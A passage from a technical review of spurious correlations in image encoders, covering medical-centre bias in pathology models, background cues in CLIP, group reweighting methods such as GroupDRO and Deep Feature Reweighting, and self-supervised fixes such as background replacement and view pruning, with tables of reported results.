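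The robustness index is calculated from the 50 nearest neighbours of every image. It is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. If an average of 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Neighbours that share both are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, which moves the index towards 1, so small differences in the index can reflect larger differences in how the features are organised.

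The table shows the index for five of the encoders and the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on their features. For Virchow2, the classifiers used the shorter of its two feature vectors.

| Encoder | Medical centre | Cancer type | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |
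| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 1.2 |

The centre was easier to identify than the cancer in every case. Some centres had no images of certain cancers, but this can't explain the result, because a classifier given only the cancer type could identify the centre at most 25% of the time. Virchow2 was the only encoder with an index above 1, yet a linear classifier could still identify the centre from its features almost perfectly. This is possible because the index measures which property dominates, not whether the features encode the centre.

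To see how this affects predictions, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier on breast and colon images, which came from all five centres. Each error results from neighbours with the wrong cancer type. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

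A linear classifier can give the centre less weight, but it tended to fail on the same images. This suggests that the centre contributed to its errors too, although some images may be hard for any classifier. The task is also easier than most real diagnoses, because each cancer came from a different organ, and a pathologist would normally know the organ.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour, is closer to clinical practice. Even the best encoders lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data greatly reduced this drop, so the features must have contained most of the information needed for the diagnosis. The study concludes that encoders such as UNI2-h give more weight to biological information than to staining differences, a more favourable view than de Jong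 and colleagues take.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the earlier work to 20 encoders with a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). Linear probes could identify the medical centre of most images from every encoder's features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, summarises the preprint's other results. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised scale with a maximum of 1, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (ρ = 0.692). Standardising stain colours and correcting features for differences between centres did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy across centres.

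More training can raise the robustness index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 in the average index, with results converging towards about 0.9. The fine-tuning had little effect on how well neighbouring images matched in biological class. As with Virchow2's high score, however, a probe might still be able to identify the centre when the index is 0.9.

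### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Backgrounds are the most familiar spurious cue, but the evidence that released encoders rely on them is less clear than the evidence for camera and hospital traces. Wang and colleagues created the CounterAnimal dataset in 2024 to test CLIP on real photos. They divided each animal's photos into a common set with typical backgrounds and an uncommon set with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) summarises their finding that CLIP models matched photos to animal names reasonably well on the common set and significantly worse on the uncommon one.

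CounterAnimal has no matched control like the one Xiao and colleagues used, so its photos with unusual backgrounds may be harder for other reasons too. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by cropping the photos around the animals and replacing the backgrounds with grey. The CLIP models from the original study still did worse on the uncommon set, so backgrounds can't explain the whole gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined which parts of the photos influenced one CLIP model and concluded that the two sets partly separate easy photos from hard ones. It also introduces COVAR, a dataset with controlled variations, and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP.

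CLIP may be less vulnerable to some visual cues than other classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether classifiers could distinguish real examples of an ImageNet class from images that contained only a misleading cue. The cues included 50 found by Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. But CLIP did much worse when images contained misleading text, as it did with the truck logos.

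There is also a hint that some encoders resist the best-known background cue. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, wanted to use Waterbirds to test a method for removing spurious features from DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). Their score was

(accuracy after removal − accuracy with biased training) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy with biased training).

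The score is useful only if biased training lowers accuracy. If accuracy falls from 96% to 95%, the score's denominator is one point, so a chance difference of one point changes the score by 100%. Dhimoila and colleagues dropped the test because the three encoders did not seem to pick up the correlation, which made the scores too noisy to use.

This is weak evidence because it comes from a remark in an appendix that gives no accuracies for any group. It also concerns what new heads use, not whether the features encode the background. All three encoders had probably seen many birds in training, which would make it easier for a head to rely on the birds. Other encoders behave differently. For instance, CLIP misclassified about half of the waterbirds on land in the experiment by Chen, Li and Peng.

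### Objective or training data?

Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to camera and compression traces, and self-supervised encoders the least. This doesn't show that captions are the cause, because CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images with different augmentations. Ramos and colleagues suspected the augmentations, because self-supervised methods usually distort colours and blur images heavily, while caption training usually doesn't. Experiments by Stojnić and colleagues support this, since heavier augmentations reduced sensitivity without any change of objective or dataset. Weakening the correlation in the data also reduced sensitivity. Encoders trained on labels varied too, with ConvNeXts much more sensitive than many others, which is further evidence that the objective is only one factor.

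In pathology, the ranking may be reversed. Many pathology encoders trained without labels encode almost perfectly which medical centre a slide came from, and Kömen and colleagues found that aligning images with text reduced the risk of errors caused by the centre. This is possibly because two crops from one slide share the same stain, which helps to match them, whereas text about the slide mostly describes the tissue. On the web, by contrast, captions are correlated with camera settings.

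Reliance on logos is just as hard to attribute to the training objective. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that CLIP responds to text because words in an image help match it to its caption, and that SimCLR and Barlow Twins respond to people because a person in the middle of a photo usually survives cropping. Both explanations are plausible, but CLIP also trained on web images, which may contain more text. A controlled comparison like that of Shi and colleagues could separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data.

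## Does reweighting labelled data clean the features or only the classifier?

Released encoders were less sensitive to compression when compression was less strongly correlated with the training labels. Researchers can weaken such a correlation in an existing labelled dataset by giving more weight to images from small groups. This greatly improves worst-group accuracy, but most of the improvement comes from the classifier. Features from ordinary training usually encode the object about as well as features from group-robust training, which can still encode the spurious cue.

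### Balancing the groups

Group weighting multiplies the loss of each image by n/(4nᵍ), where n is the number of training images, nᵍ is the number in the image's group, and 4 is the number of groups. Class weighting balances only the classes in the same way, so it needs no labels for the cue. The table shows the effect of each method on Waterbirds.

| Group | Images | Group weight per image | Share of total, unweighted | Share, class-weighted | Share, group-weighted |
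|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 73.0% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 22.0% | 47.5% | 25% |

With group weights, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the unweighted images but only 50% of the weighted ones, so the background alone no longer helps. With class weights, that classifier is still right 95% of the time.

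Group subsampling discards images instead of weighting them. Keeping only 56 from each group throws away 95% of the training set.

### GroupDRO and Just Train Twice

Group weighting fixes the weights in advance, although some groups may be harder to learn than others. GroupDRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of maxᵍ (1/nᵍ) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summing over the images in group g.

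Here θ is the network's parameters and ℓ is the loss on one image. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q for each group. At each step it draws an image from a random group, multiplies that group's q by e^(η × loss), rescales all the q values to add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's q. Suppose η is 0.01 and two groups start with equal q values and have losses that stay at 2 and 0.1. After 100 updates for each group, the q of the group with the higher loss is 6.7 times that of the other.

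Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some set of fixed group weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO. They also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, which deep networks have. In their experiments, group weighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO.

Both methods need a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by giving extra weight to the training images that a briefly trained first network misclassifies. If E is the set of these images, the second network minimizes

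λ·Σ ℓ over images in E + Σ ℓ over all other images.

If the first Waterbirds network classifies birds by background alone, E contains the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. With λ = 19, these count as 3,496 and 1,064 images, almost the same as the 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background no longer predicts the bird. With λ = 100, images whose background doesn't match the bird would make up 84% of the weighted data, and the second network could learn the reverse shortcut.

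Both λ and the length of the first training run therefore matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing settings, which must have group labels. On average over two image and two text datasets, their method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so every method in the table used group labels for that purpose.

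| Method | Group labels for training images? | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Class weighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Group weighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

ERM scored far higher here than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, where it was tuned over fewer settings and reached 63.7% and 47.8%. Just Train Twice did no better than this well-tuned ERM. Worst-group accuracy fell for every method in the table when Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. Averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets, the drop ranged from 10.4 points for group subsampling to 19.7 for Just Train Twice. Group labels therefore mattered more in the validation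 set than in the training set.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

Large networks can often classify every training image correctly, including those from small groups. They can then keep lowering the loss by making all their scores larger. Under the logistic loss, an image with weight k and a large margin m has a gradient proportional to about

k·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log k)).

Weighting an image by k has the same effect as reducing its margin by log k. For waterbirds on land, which count 62 times as much as landbirds on land, log k is 4.1. If the landbirds have a margin of 5, the waterbirds need a margin of 9.1 for the two gradients to be equal. If the landbirds have a margin of 100, the waterbirds need 104.1, which is only 4% more. As the scores grow, the weights have less influence on where the boundary lies.

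For linear classifiers on separable data, training with unregularized gradient descent eventually finds the maximum-margin boundary, whose position depends on the training examples but not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks behave similarly by training them to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relationship to the share of images classified as dogs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later analysed this effect theoretically.

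An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights and so keeps the scores from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of the class weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, which there is no obvious way to choose.

GroupDRO has the same difficulty, because when every training image has a loss near zero, the worst group does too. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO network fitted the CelebA training set perfectly and had 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group, the same as ERM. A much stronger L2 penalty raised this to 86.7%, and stopping after one pass through the data raised it to 88.3%.

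Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss when choosing the worst group, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for landbirds on land. Choosing C on the validation set raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

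A synthetic example from a 2020 paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues shows how a network can fit the exceptions without learning the core feature. In the version that Idrissi and colleagues used, the core feature separates the classes almost perfectly, the cue is four times as large as the core feature, and another 1,200 features are pure noise. ERM used the cue for most examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise features. With group weighting, the classifier used the core feature only if training stopped early. With group subsampling, it did so even without early stopping, because removing examples changes the maximum-margin boundary while weighting them doesn't.

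Idrissi and colleagues found a similar difference in deep networks. When they used a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group weighting and 10.3 for GroupDRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

If an ERM encoder has already learned the core feature, there may be no need to train it again. Deep Feature Reweighting, by Kirichenko and colleagues, corrects only the last layer:

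1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training images, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the head, and compute the features of a separate set of images that have group labels.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group in that set and an equal number of random images from each other group.
4. Fit a new linear head to these features by logistic regression. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many of the weights to zero.
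5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random images, and average the heads.

On Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 images to fit 2,048 weights. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the L1 penalty and 87.7% without it. The table compares these results with those of the other methods.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
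| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Deep Feature Reweighting did about as well as GroupDRO without changing the encoder or using group labels for the training set. However, it had the advantage of training its head on validation images that GroupDRO and Just Train Twice used only to choose settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA.

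They attribute this drop to the encoder having already fitted those images, which makes the images' features differ from those of new images in the same group. To check, they trained another CelebA encoder without any photos of blond men, then used the training set's photos of blond men to fit the head. Worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, higher than when the encoder had also been trained on those photos.

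Refitting the last layer can't always replace retraining the encoder. Networks trained on ImageNet, for example, often classify by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on a version of ImageNet with altered textures and raised this to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on those altered images followed shape 81.4% of the time.

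### Comparing the features

GroupDRO trains the encoder and the head together, so its high worst-group accuracy could come from either. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the two by training encoders with different methods and then fitting a new head to each with Deep Feature Reweighting. If GroupDRO produces better features for the object, its encoder should still reach higher worst-group accuracy than the others after they all get new heads.

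On Waterbirds, GroupDRO had no advantage over ERM after both networks' heads were refitted. Refitting raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the GroupDRO network's accuracy went from 90.6% to 90.0%. In similar comparisons on four image datasets and two text datasets, no reweighting method tested beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting.

Other results also suggest that differences in worst-group accuracy come from the head. The best GroupDRO networks gained nothing from a new head, except on satellite photos, where the new head also adapted to images from later years. GroupDRO networks that had become worse during long training often recovered with a new head, so they had not lost the core feature. Of the L2 penalty strengths tested with ERM on CelebA, zero gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the head was refitted and the highest after.

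Izmailov and colleagues also trained heads to predict the cue from ERM features. On Waterbirds, these heads identified the background with about 91% accuracy in the worst group. Training on CelebA hair colour made gender harder to recover from many networks, but training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to recover.

Deep Feature Reweighting leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can't remove spurious information from the features. GroupDRO could in principle, but when Deng and colleagues used it to train an encoder on CelebA, the features still encoded gender.

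### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between ERM and GroupDRO. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, all with ERM, and refitted their heads. The best was ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard 1,000-class version. It reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy before refitting usually had higher worst-group accuracy afterwards. Vision transformers had no general advantage over convolutional networks.

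For a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet labels worked best, but DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins worked nearly as well. Starting from random weights was much worse on Waterbirds and satellite photos, and somewhat worse on CelebA.

The Waterbirds results should be interpreted cautiously because many of the dataset's bird species are also classes in the larger version of ImageNet. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on that version scored 94.0% with a new head before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. When the features are already this good, it is hard to tell from Waterbirds whether GroupDRO would learn better features of the birds than ERM. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main test of feature learning. Training on CelebA, satellite photos and chest X-rays improved the features of every network, so the small difference between methods on those datasets is more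 informative than the same result on Waterbirds.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested Deep Feature Reweighting on photos of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto photos of malignant lesions to create this missing group for validation and testing.

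| Group | ERM | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper reports that worst-group accuracy improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but it defines the worst group as the one where ERM did worst. Benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, so by the usual definition, the lowest accuracy of any group, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%.

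The ERM results don't clearly show reliance on the patch either. If the network relied on it, pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion should have made a benign prediction more likely, but accuracy was about the same with and without one. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, which may explain many of the errors. After refitting, accuracy was much higher on images with patches than on those without. The new head may have learned to distinguish pasted patches, which appeared only on malignant lesions, from real ones, which appeared only on benign lesions.

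Le and colleagues also examined which parts of the photos activated individual features. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the features, including some that responded mainly to patches. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion in photos without a patch but to the patch in photos with one. A linear head can't fix such a feature by changing its weight, because the same weight applies to both responses, so it can only compensate by using other features. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the activation maps may be inaccurate, but the maps suggest why retraining the last layer may not be enough when the encoder mixes the cue with the core feature.

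### Refitting with fewer group labels

Several later methods reduce the need for a separate, group-labelled set. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the encoder on one part of the training data and the head on another, so that the head is not fitted to images the encoder may have memorised. The method can use group labels from the training set or only from the validation set, and it compared favourably with GroupDRO and Just Train Twice in both cases.

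*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) removes the need for a group-balanced set. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the method keeps a random portion of the training images out of encoder training, then refits the head on them with weights that depend on each image's loss. Like Just Train Twice, it uses errors to find the small groups, so it could also give mislabelled images extra weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which Deep Feature Reweighting performed best on average among many methods when the spurious attributes were unknown.

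Another option is to change how the encoder trains. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher learning rates made networks more robust and easier to compress. They also improved the features, which made more use of core properties and separated the classes better. This training needs no group labels, but choosing the learning rate by worst-group accuracy does.

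## Can self-supervised pretraining be fixed by resampling or by changing the views?

Reweighting labelled data helps a classifier because it makes the background a poor predictor of the label. A self-supervised loss uses no labels, and balancing the groups doesn't change what two views of one image have in common. If both views show the same pond, the encoder can still match them by it.

### Balancing the groups

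Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by pretraining SimSiam from random weights on rebalanced versions of five datasets. They rebalanced the data by downsampling (also called group subsampling), by upsampling, which repeats images from the small groups, or by matching the group proportions of the validation set. They then trained a head on balanced groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy after pretraining on the original data and the change in percentage points with each strategy.

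| Dataset | Original data | Matched to validation set | Downsampled | Upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | −1.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7% | −8.7 | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | −3.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | −8.3 | −14.4 | −19.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

(The paper's summary of these results gives the Colored MNIST baseline as 75.4%, but that is the score after upsampling. The differences are relative to 80.7%, the baseline in its other tables.)

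No strategy helped on every dataset. The baseline scores vary by about two points on Waterbirds and MetaShift and nine on Spurious CIFAR-10, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

In contrastive pretraining, balancing the groups increases the reward for storing the bird but doesn't reduce the reward for storing the background. Suppose half the images show land and half show water. The background then provides one bit of information for finding an image's partner, whether or not the groups are balanced. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images, the type of bird adds only 0.29 bits once the encoder has stored the background. In balanced data, it adds a full bit. But if crops often cut off the bird, much of that increase is lost. In the four-group example, the groups were already balanced, and the encoder still stored the background first.

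Resampling also has side effects. Downsampling Waterbirds leaves very few images for pretraining, while upsampling repeatedly shows the encoder the same few images of waterbirds on land.

### Favouring images the encoder learns slowly

Two other sampling methods report gains, and neither needs group labels for pretraining. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, choose images according to how quickly the encoder learns them:

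1. In each epoch, measure how similar the embeddings of an image's two views are, and keep a running average sᵢ for each image.
2. Set a threshold s* at a low percentile of these averages.
3. Give each image the weight max(0, s* − γ(sᵢ − s*)).
4. Draw training images with probability proportional to their weights.

With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, an image whose average is 10% below the threshold is twice as likely to be drawn as one at the threshold. An image more than 10% above the threshold cannot be drawn until the next update of the weights, which happens every 2 to 20 epochs.

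The method assumes that the slowly learned images mostly conflict with the correlation. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class of object usually has its own type of image corruption. But an image could also be slow to learn because it is cluttered or shows something rare, and the method would favour it too.

When the corruption matched the class in 95% of training images, the method raised SimCLR's accuracy on test images with random corruptions from 44.1% to 48.0%. At 99.5%, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 24.2%. Barlow Twins, SimSiam and DINO also gained between one and four points at every level tested. At the 95% level, implicit feature modification, Robinson and colleagues' remedy, reached at most 45.4% with SimCLR.

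The gains on real images were small. On CelebA, the share of blond men whom the classifier identified as blond rose from 37.2% to 38.9%, which is three more of the 180 blond men in the test set. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to recognise scans with no abnormal findings, which are less common among patients over 90. In that age group, the share of these scans that the classifier recognised rose from 31.6% to 34.8%.

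Zhu and colleagues trained their heads on the same biased data as the encoder, a setup similar to the biased-head test, but had no balanced head for comparison. So the gains could mean that the features encode the object better, or only that they encode the cue at a smaller scale. They also found that the method spread the features' variance more evenly across directions, which would fit either explanation.

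### Matching the images in a batch

Sampling can also control which images the encoder has to tell apart. When every image in a batch has the same background, encoding that background does not help distinguish them, as with colour in Robinson and colleagues' experiments. Conditional sampling builds such batches, but it needs a label for the cue. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to infer the cue instead in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*.

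They treat one view of an image, the anchor a, as the label for the other view, x⁺. They assume that x⁺ depends on the anchor and on a hidden variable s, such as the background or style. In an ordinary batch, s may be correlated with the anchor and so help to identify it. The aim is to build batches in which the two are independent:

p(x⁺, a, s) = p(x⁺ | a, s) · p(a) · p(s).

Qiang and colleagues proved that an encoder trained on such batches has the lowest possible worst-case loss across a varied family of environments that differ in how s relates to the anchor. The proof assumes that both a and s can be recovered from x⁺, apart from noise. The algorithm has three steps:

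1. Train a variational autoencoder on the pairs of views to infer s for each pair.
2. For each pair, use s to calculate the probability of every anchor in the dataset. This list of probabilities serves as a balancing score, a tool statisticians use to compare treated and untreated patients who are otherwise similar.
3. Pick one pair at random and fill the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to it.

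If the scores match perfectly, a and s are independent within the batch. In practice, matches are only approximate, and the computation needed to find them grows with the square of the number of images.

A more serious problem is that s isn't guaranteed to represent the background. Qiang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters are unique up to a simple transformation, given an assumed family of distributions for s, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model finds the spurious variable. If s captured the type of bird instead, each batch would contain one type of bird on many backgrounds, and the encoder would need the background to tell the images apart.

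The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 19.2% to 24.9% with SimCLR and from 17.6% to 22.1% with a masked autoencoder. It raised SimCLR's accuracy from 12.7% to 23.5% on a version of Colored MNIST whose colours are reversed in the test set. It also raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%, so at least some of its benefit may be unrelated to any particular cue.

### Why the sampling results differ

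The findings conflict less than they seem to. Upsampling and learning-speed sampling both helped on CelebA, the only dataset that both Hamidieh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used. On Waterbirds, the gain of 5.7 points for Qiang and colleagues' SimCLR is larger than any that Hamidieh and colleagues found, but it starts from a much lower score. A worst-group accuracy of about 20% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so those classifiers were probably relying on the background. Relying on the background would not have helped Hamidieh and colleagues' balanced head, and its 48.3% mainly reflects how little the features encoded about the birds.

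The type of head could account for much of the disagreement. If a sampling method slightly reduces the cue's scale, a head trained on biased data may improve while one trained on balanced data stays the same. The methods also differ in that group resampling fixes the proportions in advance, whereas learning-speed sampling changes them during training. Batch matching affects which images a contrastive loss compares, but SimSiam doesn't compare different images. None of these papers compared the three approaches with the same encoder and head.

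### Cropping around objects

Changing the views addresses the problem more directly than resampling, because it changes which properties a positive pair shares. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) showed that methods based on cropping learn features that tolerate partly hidden objects but not changes of viewpoint. It also found that these methods benefit from datasets like ImageNet, where most photos centre on one object. In busier photos, two crops can show different objects, such as a fork and a plate of food.

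Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning*, studied 212,753 photos with about 12 objects each. An algorithm that needs no labels proposes up to ten boxes around possible objects. The method picks one box and takes the first view from inside it and the second from a slightly larger version of the box. This raised MoCo-v2's mean average precision from 49.8 to 58.6, compared with 66.3 for supervised training. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 68.0%.

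The researchers enlarged the box to keep some of the surroundings. When they took both crops from inside hand-labelled object boxes, the score was 45.3, lower than with ordinary cropping. They conclude that context helps on photos with many objects. Object-aware cropping therefore makes it more likely that two views show the same object, but it doesn't train the encoder to ignore the background next to that object.

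*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) treats these as two separate problems. It restricts crops to a single object and blends each image with a background from another image, changing the areas outside the object most. The contrastive model itself estimates where the objects are, so the method needs no separate segmentation model. But if the model mistakes the background for the object, blending could preserve the background instead.

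### Replacing the background

In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) used a saliency detector, a network that finds the most prominent part of an image, to separate the foreground from the background. They replaced the background with plain grey or with the background of another image. For MoCo-v2, they also added a comparison image with the same background as the first view but a different foreground.

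The extra comparison image makes the background misleading rather than just useless. In the earlier example with four images, the InfoNCE loss was 0.001 when only the right partner was similar. An encoder could achieve this by storing only the background. If the two views of an image then get different random backgrounds, that encoder can only guess, and the loss rises to 1.39. If one of the other images also has the first view's background, the loss rises to 8.0.

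MoCo-v2's ImageNet accuracy was 67.7% with ordinary views. It rose to 69.1% with random backgrounds in both views, and to 69.7% when the matched comparison image was added. Using less accurate foreground masks, from a detector trained without labels, lowered the 69.7% only to 69.5%. Replacing or removing backgrounds also improved BYOL and the clustering-based method SwAV by 0.6 to 1.4 points, but it did not improve supervised training.

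Ryali and colleagues had not assumed that accuracy would improve, because backgrounds often help to predict the class of test images too. They replaced backgrounds only occasionally, which may be one reason accuracy didn't suffer. In the MoCo-v2 comparison, each view had a 10% chance of getting a new background, so 81% of pairs kept the original background in both views. Encoding the background still helped to match those pairs. Replacing every background would remove that benefit, but it could also make the encoder less useful for tasks that depend on backgrounds, such as mapping habitats.

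### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can now make many backgrounds for the same object. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use this to make positive pairs:

1. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text description, finds the object named by the image's label.
2. The Segment Anything Model outlines the object.
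3. FLUX.1-Fill, an image generator, paints four new backgrounds from written prompts, such as a misty lake or a forest floor.
4. The object is pasted back, and the detector checks that it is still recognisable.
5. Two of the resulting variants form a positive pair for the same contrastive loss as SimCLR's.

Yadav and colleagues start with a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet, train it on these pairs for ten epochs, and then fine-tune it for two epochs with equal group weights and four with GroupDRO.

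| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| Generated pairs, then GroupDRO | 92.5% | 81.7% |

On Waterbirds, the method's lead over Deep Feature Reweighting is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on MetaShift is much larger. However, the test images in this version of the dataset show cats and dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Hamidieh and colleagues.

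Without the contrastive stage, GroupDRO on the generated images scored 89.6% on Waterbirds, less than ordinary GroupDRO trained without them. The pairing therefore made the generated images useful, but it raised accuracy only a little above that of ordinary GroupDRO. Using the same learning rate for every layer during fine-tuning had a larger effect, lowering the full method's score to 85.8%. Yadav and colleagues report only the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers, which doesn't show how much background information the encoder had lost.

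The method also needs much more information than ordinary self-supervised learning. It uses class labels to find the objects, group labels for GroupDRO, and prompts written by someone who already suspects that the background is a spurious cue. It leaves out images in which the detector can't find the object, which may be the hardest ones. Both variants contain the same cut-out object, so the encoder can match them by the object's pose or position instead of its species.

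### Pruning one view's encoder

Hamidieh and colleagues propose LateTVG (late-layer transformation-based view generation), which doesn't require anyone to name or locate the spurious cue. It changes the network that processes one of the two views, rather than the images. The first view goes through the normal encoder, and the second goes through a copy in which the smallest weights in the last few layers have been pruned, or set to zero. Training makes the two outputs agree, and later classifiers use the normal encoder.

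The researchers suggest that pruning makes a network forget images from small groups first, which would raise the loss on those images and give them more influence. They tried several pruning settings for each dataset. The table shows worst-group accuracy with a balanced head.

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, mean of five best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
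| Colored MNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% |
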